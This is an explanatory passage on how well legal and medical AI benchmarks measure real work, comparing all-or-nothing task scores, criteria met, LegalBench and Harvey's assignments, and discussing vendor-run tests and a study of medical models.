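Harvey, a legal-technology company, wrote longer assignments. In one, the model receives the contracts and an internal memo from a planned acquisition. It must find the clauses that a change of ownership would trigger and those that restrict transferring a contract, then write a report for the deal team. *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB* (Baruo, 2026) reports that the collection has more than 1,200 tasks and 75,000 criteria, or about 60 per task. When Harvey published its first results in May 2026, leading models met every criterion on fewer than 10% of the tasks.

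By November, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 had the best result on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, completing 20.8% of tasks. The same model met 94.4% of the individual criteria, but one miss fails a whole task. On a task with 60 criteria, a model that meets 94.4% of them misses three or four on average. If the misses fell at random, it would complete only about 3% of such tasks. The actual rate is much higher, so the misses must be concentrated in some of the tasks.

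A partner who will check the report line by line can treat the 94% as the more useful number, but a client who will rely on the report unchecked needs the 20.8%.

All-or-nothing scores can also produce odd rankings. In Vals AI (2026), a leaderboard for its own version of Harvey's benchmark, GPT-6 Astra passed 7.1% of tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 5.0%, ranking 32nd and 37th. Hy4 Preview passed 8.8% and cost about $1 per task, compared with $25 for GPT-6 Astra. If the test had 240 tasks, which would fit these percentages, GPT-6 Astra passed 17 and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 12, a difference that could easily be chance.

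### The same models on clauses and on assignments

Thomson Reuters ran ten models on LegalBench and on Harvey's assignments, and the same models also wrote legal research reports, so the company's figures are the most useful side-by-side comparison. The table shows six of the models. The figures for Harvey's assignments are probably shares of criteria met, since pass rates for whole tasks are much lower.

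| Model | LegalBench | Legal research reports | Harvey's assignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.8% | 90.8% | 86.9% |
| Thomson 1.0 Large | 82.3% | 88.9% | 85.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.8% | 84.0% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 85.9% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 78.8% | 87.3% | 70.6% |
| Snowdon 1.0 Large | 82.8% | 78.4% | 56.3% |

Across all ten models, LegalBench scores have a rank correlation of about −0.16 with scores on Harvey's assignments and zero with scores on the research reports. The correlation between the assignments and the reports is 0.83, so these two kinds of long task seem to measure something in common that LegalBench misses. Part of it may be skill at handling files and search tools, which a law firm also needs.

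Ten models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. Excluding the two that did worst on Harvey's assignments raises the correlation with LegalBench to 0.40. One of those two led LegalBench and came second on a separate set of contract-understanding tests. It could evidently read contracts, so it probably struggled to carry a long assignment through to a finished document.

Three related models in the table provide a better test than the correlation. Thomson and Snowdon are both versions of Qwen3.5 that their developers trained further, Snowdon to change its values and Thomson for professional work, including the use of tools. Their LegalBench scores rose by similar amounts, 4.0 points for Snowdon and 3.5 for Thomson. On Harvey's assignments, Snowdon scored 14 points lower than Qwen3.5 and Thomson scored 15 points higher, a gap of 29 points between two models with almost the same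 LegalBench score.

The gap can be even wider among smaller models. Gemma 4 31B scored 83.1% on LegalBench, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.8, but only 34.2% on Harvey's assignments, compared with 86.9% for Opus. Chen and colleagues ran the small models at medium reasoning effort, which may have lowered Gemma's score by a few points but is unlikely to have lowered it by 50.

These figures come from a vendor, Thomson Reuters, and one of the models is its own product. It ran every model on the same prompts with the same tools, though it can't control how other companies run their models internally. It also had little reason to make LegalBench look like a poor predictor.

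*There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons for caution about company tests. An academic study found that a Thomson Reuters research tool made things up in 33% of queries, while the company's own tests found an error rate of 10%. Paxton AI advertised a score above 94% on a benchmark so easy that a simple program that looks only at which words appear does almost as well. Companies can also stay out of comparisons. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis chose not to join the 2025 test of legal research, and vLex withdrew before publication.

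Guha and colleagues add that the field has no accepted measure of a good contract. Two careful testers could therefore rank the same models differently even on realistic work, as happened with the two Chinese benchmarks.

### Medicine

In medicine, the link between multiple-choice scores and performance on other tasks looks just as weak. In *Automatic Evaluation of Healthcare LLMs Beyond Question-Answering*, Arias-Duart, Martin-Torres and colleagues (2025) tested up to 12 open models on medical exam questions and on tasks such as writing clinical notes, recommending treatment and summarising records. Among the open-ended tasks, only writing clinical notes correlated positively with multiple-choice accuracy, and only weakly. Summarising correlated negatively, which the researchers think may be because a summary needs little medical knowledge when the facts are already in the text.

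The medical evidence against multiple choice is weaker than it looks. With 12 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be unlikely to arise by chance. The researchers also had no doctors to mark the answers. Most of their measures compare the wording of an answer with a reference text, and the one model judge changed its marks considerably when the researchers reworded the same answer. Marking this unreliable would hide a real link. Two tests of clinical note-taking didn't correlate strongly with each other either.
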